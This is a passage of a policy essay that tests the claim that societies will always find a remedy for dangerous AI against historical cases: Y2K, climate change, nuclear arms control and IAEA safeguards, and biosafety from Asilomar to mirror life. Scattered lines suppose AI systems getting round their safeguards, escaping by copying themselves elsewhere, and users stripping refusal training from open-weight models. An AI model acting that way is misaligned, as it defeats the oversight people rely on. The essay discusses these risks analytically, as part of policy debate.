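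The sceptics have a good argument too. The economist John Quiggin pointed out in 2005 that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare came through with few problems. They should have suffered badly if the danger had been as great as the consultants said. They avoided this partly because they relied less on old custom-built software and received corrected versions of standard programs that others had paid to fix. They could also repair many faults after they appeared, which partly supports Quiggin's case because it means some of the advance spending was unnecessary. The fault was real and would have caused a lot of disruption if left unrepaired, but the predictions of general collapse were probably wrong even for a world that had done much less to prepare.

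The Y2K deadline made the response easier, because everybody knew the date and knew it couldn't be postponed. Each organisation could fix its own systems without waiting for a treaty, and would itself suffer if it didn't. Engineers could also set the clock forward, as Chrysler did, to see what broke. Nobody can do that with AI, because testing today's model doesn't show how a much more capable one will behave.

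### Slower responses and real false alarms

These four cases are a biased sample. People remember them because the problems were solved, and a list of solved problems leaves out the dangers that society has not dealt with.

Greenhouse gases are the obvious omission. In 1979, five years after the ozone warning, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but it set no binding cuts, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since Charney's report. Some of that carbon dioxide will stay in the air for thousands of years.

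Many of the same governments dealt with both problems, so general competence can't explain the different results. Fossil fuels powered almost the whole economy, every country burned them, and for decades they had no cheap substitute. A defender can reply that solar power and batteries are now cheap, so the remedy is arriving, though late. That may be true, but it would mean the response lagged by well over half a century.

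Antibiotic resistance is a harder case for the remedy argument. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it would breed resistant microbes. A large study in *The Lancet* attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 directly to resistant bacteria, and no binding treaty limits how countries use the drugs. Each new antibiotic gave doctors another remedy, but bacteria evolved resistance to these drugs, whereas cars don't adapt in ways that make seat belts stop working.

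The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out warnings that turned out to be wrong. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, mostly about health and the environment. They judged that governments had regulated something harmless in only four of them. This is some evidence against dismissing warnings in general, but they did not study predictions of human extinction, and every past prediction that the world was about to end has been wrong.

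### Where AI fits

Six cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show where responses tend to fail. In every case, somebody raised the alarm early, usually decades before governments did much. Dangers that nobody noticed would not be on the list, so the list is little evidence of how often people miss them. Finding a remedy was seldom the main obstacle either, except with climate change and resistance. Most of the delay came from getting people with power to act and then getting everybody to apply the remedy. Remedies often arrived, but with cars and leaded petrol they came after enormous harm, which humanity could survive.

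AI has some of the features that helped with ozone. A few companies build the frontier models and they need specialised chips, so governments know whom to regulate. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face also provide some warning. But the number of producers may grow if rivals catch up as quickly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, and nobody can recall an open-weight model.

In other ways AI looks more like petrol or coal. AI companies expect huge profits, and more businesses depend on the technology each year. DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it had something else to sell, but nobody yet has a superintelligence known to be safe that could replace a dangerous one. There is no agreed measurement that would settle the argument over AI as the ozone readings did for CFCs, and no known deadline. An AI system that learns to get round its safeguards would also resemble resistant bacteria,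 since a remedy that worked on one version might fail on the next.

Whether similar response lags would be short enough for AI depends on how soon it could cause irreversible harm. The shortest lags were about six years for the computer fault, counting from 1993, and thirteen years for the ozone treaty. If irreversible harm from AI is thirty years away, responses that quick would arrive in time, but responses as slow as those for seat belts or leaded petrol would not. If Dario Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months is right, even the quickest of these responses would be far too slow.

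## What does the control of nuclear weapons show?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a danger that allows no second try, because a large nuclear war could do irreparable damage in one day. Car crashes and leaded petrol did their damage gradually, which gave societies time to learn from it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but people disagree about whether to credit good management or luck.

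Trump compared AI with television and radio on GB News, not with nuclear weapons, which he discussed in connection with Iran, according to Roll Call's transcript. He sounds much less breezy about arms control. At a meeting with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in November 2026, he said reducing nuclear arsenals "is a very hard thing to do", according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

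### Who compares AI with the bomb

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most developed hopeful version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They think fear of retaliation helped prevent nuclear war and that a similar fear could restrain a race to superintelligence. But they also rank superintelligence as the most precarious invention since the nuclear bomb.

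Others use nuclear inspections, rather than deterrence, as a model for controlling AI. Bill Gates did so in his August 2026 essay, and the leaders who called for an international AI institution that September seem to have had something similar in mind.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, published *Cold War to Code War*, which cites the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as a warning. It also cites the arms limitation agreements that Washington and Moscow reached in the 1970s as a reason for hope. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the gloomier lesson that the best people can negotiate in good faith and still get nothing.

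### The case for optimism

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. About nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and others looked into building a bomb and stopped.

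Kennedy's remark was a warning in Stefan Schubert's sense, because he said it might happen unless governments prevented it. They then did much to prevent it. That August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea left.

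A wider test ban, agreed in 1996, has never come into force, but in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

It is hard to say how much the treaties did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries didn't need a bomb because an ally had promised to protect them, and some gave up pursuing one because the United States threatened to withdraw that protection. But the argument that there will always be a remedy doesn't depend on treaties. If alliances, pressure and cost all helped to keep the number of nuclear powers down, a defender of the argument can count them all as ways societies respond to a danger.

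### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. The procedure, known as *safeguards*, has four steps.

It begins with a declaration. A country reports how much nuclear material it has, where it is and what each plant does with it.

Each plant then keeps accounts, much as a bank does:

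**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for**

Suppose a plant starts the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If a count finds only 510 kg, 10 kg is missing, which is more than the 8 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Inspectors check a country's records of its nuclear material against what is in the plant. They weigh and sample material, put seals on containers and install cameras that run between visits. If the figures don't add up and the country can't explain why, the IAEA's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The agency can't force a country to comply, but it can raise the alarm, ideally before the country has had time to build a weapon.

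These controls work because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are scarce. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and enriching it takes a large plant full of specialised machines. Reactors produce plutonium, but separating it from used fuel takes another large plant. The material also can't be copied, so if someone steals 10 kg, the stock is 10 kg short.

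The system still has limits. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the accounts proving that any was missing. Before 1991, inspectors mostly visited the sites that countries declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency got wider powers afterwards. In North Korea, the inspectors found the problem in good time. By 1993 they had evidence that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and the board referred the case to the Security Council. But the people with the power to stop North Korea did not, and it tested a bomb thirteen years later.

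On GB News, Bev Turner asked Trump about the nuclear material that might remain in Iran. He said that Space Force cameras watch the sites so closely that "we know everybody that walks in and walks out". Such surveillance is useful, and it is possible because nuclear plants are large and don't move. But cameras outside a mountain can't measure how much nuclear material is inside, which was closer to what Turner had asked.

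### The plan of 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was far more ambitious than the IAEA, and it failed completely. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines that attempt for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies.

In 1944, before the first atomic bomb was built, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt that an arms race would follow unless they opened talks with the Soviet Union on international control. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but he had mainly raised the suspicion that he might be a security risk.

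By March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer had written a detailed plan for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would be too weak, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread across countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

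President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Under his version, a survey of Soviet uranium would also come first, and the Americans would keep their bombs until later. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that the Americans destroy their bombs first and that the veto stay. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed.

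Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each nearly enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The plan would have taken effect in stages, leaving whichever country moved first exposed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed Soviet secrets to it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and did not seem to fear an arms race. Many American officials gave the plan only weak support because they valued the US monopoly and, having a low opinion of Soviet technology, expected to keep it for years.

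The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The American and Soviet stockpiles together grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, and both countries built the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. In terms of the remedy argument, people noticed the problem before it existed and proposed a serious remedy within two years, but they failed to get everyone who mattered to apply it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a much weaker remedy, took effect about 26 years after Bohr's warning, and the world got through those years without a nuclear war.

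### Skill or luck?

Control of nuclear weapons has come close to failing at least once. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it. On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Satellites had detected sunlight on clouds, which the system misidentified as rocket launches.

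Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck". The historian Martin Sherwin argued much the same at length in *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020). Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, argues that experts underrate luck because they assume that if nothing exploded, somebody must have been in control.

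Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed the known close calls in 2017 and reached the opposite conclusion. He thinks prudent leaders and careful safeguards are enough to explain why none ended in war. In Petrov's case, his superiors would still have wanted confirmation from radar before launching. Simon Miles, a historian at Duke University, has argued that another famous scare, over a NATO exercise in November 1983, was much less dangerous than people say.

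Tertrais and Sherwin disagree partly about what a near miss shows. Tertrais thinks an officer who catches a false alarm shows that the system works, because he was put there to exercise judgement. Sherwin's side would ask what a different officer might have done that night. Both can be right about the same incident, because a well-designed safety system can still depend on who is on shift. The documents are also incomplete, particularly for China, India, Pakistan and Israel, and it is easier to establish that an alarm was false than how close anyone came to acting on it.

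Petrov was right because he distrusted a computer. Trump told Turner that AI would keep militaries from making stupid mistakes. It may prevent many, but it could also give people less opportunity to overrule a machine, as Petrov did. Governments seem to see the problem. *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that, in November 2026, Russia was discussing a joint commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

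### What eighty quiet years can prove

Without settling those incidents, one can ask how much survival alone shows. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of getting through 80 years without one is (1 − yearly risk)⁸⁰.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

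The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against the highest estimates of its yearly risk. Anyone who thought in 1945 that the chance was 10% each year was almost certainly wrong.

Eighty years without nuclear war are much weaker evidence about whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%. Such a record is likely if the risk is 0.1% and unsurprising if it is 1%, so it favours 0.1% by only about two to one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now see about a 67% chance that the risk is 0.1%. That still leaves roughly a 23% chance of nuclear war in the next 80 years, and more than three quarters of that chance comes from the possibility that the annual risk is 1%. It would take about 330 years without nuclear war to favour 0.1% by twenty to one.

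The risk of nuclear war has clearly not been constant. Kennedy is said to have put the odds of war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, that crisis alone carried as much risk as 80 years at about 0.5% a year. We can't tell from the quiet years whether the world is fairly safe or fairly dangerous, so any estimate has to rest mostly on 1962, 1983 and the other close calls, which is why the argument about luck matters so much.

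Most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record that control had failed, so a lack of witnesses is less of a problem for nuclear weapons than for a danger that kills everyone.

We have survived nuclear weapons for 80 years, but that record can't show whether the yearly risk is small enough to live with for centuries, and AI has no such record at all. The nuclear case is therefore weak support for the argument that there will always be a way to stop dangerous AI systems.

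### The limits that ran out

Arms control agreements often have an end date, unlike a seat belt law, which stays in force until somebody repeals it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range weapons and expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the two countries now have no legally binding limits on their strategic weapons. Christine Wormuth, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, used Turner's word when she told Michigan Public (2026) that "there are no more guardrails" on the size of the two arsenals.

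Both countries share the blame for the end of New START. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 to discourage American aid to Ukraine, though it kept observing the limits. It later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended, but Trump turned that down, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. His administration wants a better agreement that includes China. That is reasonable, because China's arsenal is growing and New START didn't cover it, but the United States could keep the old limits while it negotiates new ones.

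So far nobody is negotiating nuclear arms control. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. A day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to talk about resuming arms control negotiations (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both Washington and Moscow seem ready to deploy more weapons.

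Governments had a remedy for part of the nuclear danger, knew for years when it would expire, and let it lapse. That counts against the word "always" in Trump's remark. It doesn't mean that war is near, and the inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty remain in place.

### Could an atomic agency work for AI?

Hendrycks and his co-authors give the best reason to think governments could control AI too. Uranium was the scarce input that let governments control the spread of the bomb, and they think advanced AI chips could be used in the same way. Only a few factories make the best chips, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them, in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. An agency could require countries to declare their chips, track sales and inventories, send inspectors to data centres and report discrepancies to governments. Hendrycks and his colleagues also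 propose chips that transmit their location.

Those are the four steps of nuclear safeguards. The first two carry over fairly well to AI, but inspection is harder. Inspectors can identify plutonium without knowing what its owner intends, but the same chips can train a dangerous system, serve an ordinary chatbot or forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing without exposing the company's secrets. This problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union could not accept inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States. Hardware that proves what a chip has computed might ease the problem, if engineers can make it reliable.

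A computing threshold for AI would also have to change over time. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has used the same 8 kg threshold for decades. But the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods, so a limit that catches every dangerous system this year might miss some next year.

The comparison with nuclear weapons gets weaker once training is over, because the finished model is a file. A thief can copy it and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An inspector could count every chip in the world and still not know how many copies of the model existed. Running a powerful model takes chips, which is some protection against a thief who has few of them, but it takes far fewer than training does.

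Oppenheimer's group hoped to get round a similar difficulty by "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding a variant of the same element that would spoil it for bombs, so that countries could safely use it in power stations. Other scientists said almost at once that this would not work well enough, and they were right. Developers who train open-weight models to refuse harmful requests are relying on a comparable safeguard, and users already know how to remove the refusals.

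Zaidi and Dafoe list further differences. Governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and will push ahead whatever governments do. AI is already an important part of the economy, so controls would cost more. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb did before the diplomats met, while accidents with AI can sound far-fetched until they happen. Nuclear weapons also reach a point of diminishing returns. A country that can certainly destroy its attacker gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can accept a limit like 1,550. Nobody has found a comparable point for AI.

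Companies are probably less of an obstacle than they look. Private firms run many nuclear power stations, and they accept inspectors because their governments have agreed to inspections and national law requires them. In June 2026, Anthropic took its models offline when the American government told it to. The difficulty is getting governments to agree. At the UN Security Council that September, Dario Amodei asked countries to work out how to verify what models can do and to "establish common standards" for testing. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). In 1946 both superpowers at least said they wanted international control, though neither offered terms the other could accept.

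Zaidi and Dafoe's study is a weak guide to AI in one respect, because it concentrates on 1943 to 1951, when nearly everything failed. A study of 1957 to 1970 would have found a modest agency and a lopsided treaty that together did a lot of good. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that their history is a single case, with much better sources on the American side than the Soviet one. Some of their contrasts between nuclear weapons and AI have also become outdated since 2021. They describe AI as open and widely shared, but the leading companies have become much more secretive.

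The later history supports Signore Galilei's suggestion that a partial, targeted scheme may be more feasible than a single world monopoly on a dangerous technology. For AI, that might mean tracking chips and inspecting only the largest data centres. But such a scheme doesn't stop everyone. Five countries besides the original four now have nuclear weapons, and the world has survived that. A scheme that allowed five uncontrolled superintelligences would have failed if even one could do irreversible harm.

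### Deterrence by sabotage

Trust between countries failed in 1946, but the main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't require it. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack without expecting to be destroyed in return, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a similar condition, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which a country that tries to get superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

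The argument is that rivals have a reason to stop any country from building superintelligence, because they would be in its power if it controlled the system and in danger, along with everyone else, if it lost control. They also have the means to stop it, from secretly corrupting a training run to bombing the data centre. A government that knows this will hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, and they suggest ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to know that nobody is racing to build superintelligence.

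The proposal's main strength is that it could work even between hostile countries. Unlike Trump's answer, it also treats loss of control as a serious reason for states to act.

Deterrence by sabotage, however, depends much more on timing than nuclear deterrence does. A country whose cities have been destroyed can retaliate an hour later, and the threat deters just as well. Sabotage works only if the saboteurs notice the project, judge that it is close to something dangerous, agree to attack and do enough damage before the rival succeeds. Parliaments and engineers trying to stop a dangerous system face the same timing condition. Hendrycks and his co-authors list deciding when to act and monitoring rivals' projects among the open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. Attacking too early is also dangerous, because it may start a war between nuclear powers over a project that was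 harmless.

The threat also works only on people. Deterrence kept the peace, so far as it did, because leaders on both sides wanted to live, and because the weapons had no aims of their own and did not try to escape. A threat to bomb a data centre might persuade a government not to build a dangerous system, but it gives no protection once the system exists and has copied itself elsewhere. And a government that thinks loss of control is a hoax will not see it as a reason to stop a rival or to hold back itself.

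Advanced AI could weaken the deterrence that the proposal takes as its model. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI might locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which guarantee that a country can strike back after an attack. A government that feared losing them would have a reason to use its weapons early in a crisis, and less time to check whether an alarm was false.

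## What does biosafety show?

Inspectors can keep track of plutonium partly because it can't copy itself. Germs multiply, so they resemble a trained AI model more closely than a bomb does. The record of controlling dangerous biology may therefore be a better guide to AI than the nuclear record. The biological record includes one famous success, in the 1970s, and some bad failures.

For dangerous germs, *biosafety* means preventing accidents, such as an infection that escapes from a laboratory, and *biosecurity* means preventing theft and misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the two in much the same way, with "unintentional" release under biosafety and "intentional release" under biosecurity. AI poses a similar pair of dangers. Losing control of an AI would be an accident from its makers' point of view, while a criminal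 who uses a chatbot to plan an attack is misusing it. Researchers who fear an accident will usually follow safety rules, but somebody planning an attack will try to get around them.

### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning research that involved genes from a tumour virus. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the genes might get into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that Berg held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces both the fear and the excitement to work planned by two of Berg's graduate students,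 Janet Mertz and John Morrow.

Other teams moved faster, and by the summer of 1973 one had put new genes into bacteria and shown that they worked there. Scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered seven colleagues in April 1974. Their open letter, published in *Science* that July, asked scientists everywhere to stop such research until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but everybody observed the pause, which the National Library of Medicine calls the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

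In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976.

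The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed advance approval. A much-amended version of the guidelines is still in force. In August 2026, the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing it with a policy that would cover all biohazards but remove red tape for low-risk research.

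This is probably the best historical case for the claim that people will find a way to control a dangerous technology. Scientists noticed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, stopped work and wrote rules in two years, whereas seat belts and unleaded petrol took decades to adopt. They then loosened the rules when the evidence justified it.

### Why the biologists could stop

Few laboratories could do the work in 1974. The people who signed the letter included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who led the field, so the signers were mostly asking themselves to stop. The pause lasted about seven months, and at worst a scientist could lose some progress and perhaps credit for a discovery.

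The NIH also had strong leverage over anyone tempted to continue, because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw the money. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Local politicians stepped in at least once, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for some months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

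The scientists were also lucky that the hazard turned out to be small. In 1977 a team in San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for insulin, used material that the NIH had not yet certified. Nobody was harmed, because the material was safe. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competing researchers can agree to stop, but weak evidence that their rules would keep something really dangerous contained.

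### What Asilomar left out

Some scholars think the meeting succeeded only because its organisers kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants at the start that they would leave aside biological weapons and using the technique to alter human beings. They hardly discussed business either, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech the following year. The historian Susan Wright and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, both argue that the scientists turned a broad public question into a technical one about laboratory safety, which they could answer themselves.

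The organisers had a fair excuse, because no group of 150 people could have settled the ethics of human genetic engineering in four days. If they had tried, they might have agreed on no rules at all. Diplomats had also just negotiated a treaty on biological weapons, so it was reasonable to think that somebody else was dealing with those weapons.

A narrow agreement on AI might be possible for the same reason. Companies could agree on how to test a model before release without deciding who should get the profits or whether armies should use it. But this works only if someone else handles what the agreement leaves out. With biological weapons, the diplomats did much worse than the scientists.

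### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. It has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

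One of those five members, the Soviet Union, cheated from the start. It helped to draft the convention, then set up a secret weapons programme behind Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its size only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain.

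In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. News reached the West within a year. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the facility. The accident was deadly enough for foreign governments to notice, but they could not agree on what it meant, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade.

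From 1995 to 2001, diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. A similar problem helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946. Inspection is also harder for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory and there is no scarce ingredient to count.

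The convention may still have done some good. No country seems to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1945, and few seem to have wanted them. But generals had their own reasons to avoid a weapon that might infect their troops, so it is hard to say how much the convention helped.

### Accidents in good laboratories

The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in Britain, whose darkroom was above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later, less than a year after the last natural case, in Somalia. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, but nobody has established how it reached her. The World Health Organization had already refused to make the laboratory an approved smallpox centre, partly because of safety concerns.

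Health officials traced and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and only her mother caught the disease, and she survived. Governments then reduced the number of laboratories that held smallpox to two, one in the United States and one in Russia. Both measures support the optimists, since people contained the accident and made another one less likely. But in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH's campus near Washington, so the reduction had missed samples that nobody remembered.

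Other escapes may have spread much further. A strain of flu that had disappeared in the 1950s came back in 1977 almost unchanged and travelled round the world. A virus circulating in nature would have mutated in the meantime, so many virologists suspect a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the Republican majority on a committee of Congress concluded in 2024 that the virus probably came from an accident linked to research, while the Democrats thought a natural origin was also plausible. If the cause was an accident, investigators have been unable to prove it for years, which makes it much harder for governments to agree on a remedy.

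### Fifteen years without a settled rule

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but a small part could make a disease deadlier or more contagious. Supporters say this work helps scientists prepare vaccines and anticipate how viruses will change. Critics reply that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent. The argument became public in 2011, after scientists made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals.

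| Date | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Bird flu researchers pause their own work |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for some research on influenza and two other viral diseases |
| December 2017 | The health department adopts a review process, which ends its pause |
| May 2024 | The White House publishes a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025 |
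| 5 May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 120 days |
| 20 July 2026 | The replacement bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| Mid-November 2026 | Projects that the NIH has flagged remain paused while it prepares guidance |

The 2012 pause resembled Asilomar on a smaller scale. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the researchers stopped voluntarily and that the government published new rules soon after they resumed. But the rules did not settle the argument, and after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the White House imposed its own pause. Officials then deliberated for three years. The Congressional Research Service notes that only the health department set up the kind of review the White House recommended in 2017.

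Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research, gave the 2024 policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Universities spent a year preparing for it. Trump signed his order the day before the policy was due to start (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025), so it never took effect. His officials then missed their own deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

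Scientists are still unsure what the 2026 policy covers. Lipsitch thinks officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease.

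The policy also has a large gap, because it applies only to research institutions that take federal money. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping everyone else would require a new law. No general federal law governs laboratory safety. A separate programme covers anyone who holds certain listed germs and toxins, but a private company working on anything else is mostly outside the federal rules.

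The government's defenders can say that it acted when it was worried. It stopped the funding twice, and the second stop is still in force, so the public has had some protection while officials argue. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also found that federal departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations the office made on laboratory safety over a decade. The remaining nine include some of the most important, such as putting a single body in charge of assessing the risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones.

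GAO suggests one reason why the dispute over gain-of-function research has lasted nearly four times as long as ChatGPT has existed. It found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but no agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines and treatments. People who agree about a risk can still disagree about what to give up to reduce it. The same is true of AI, where the promised benefits and the sums of money involved are much larger.

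### Mirror life

Biologists have tried to act on one danger, mirror life, before it exists. Many molecules in living things could come in either of two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) explains that mirror life is a hypothetical organism built from the opposite forms. A mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and it would have few natural predators.

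In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe. They thought that creating them was at least ten years away. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they did not believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

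The response has been fairly quick. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers concluded that mirror life "could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank that quoted this judgement, set up an international group to work on policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders. In July 2026, nineteen months after the warning, the American government included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban.

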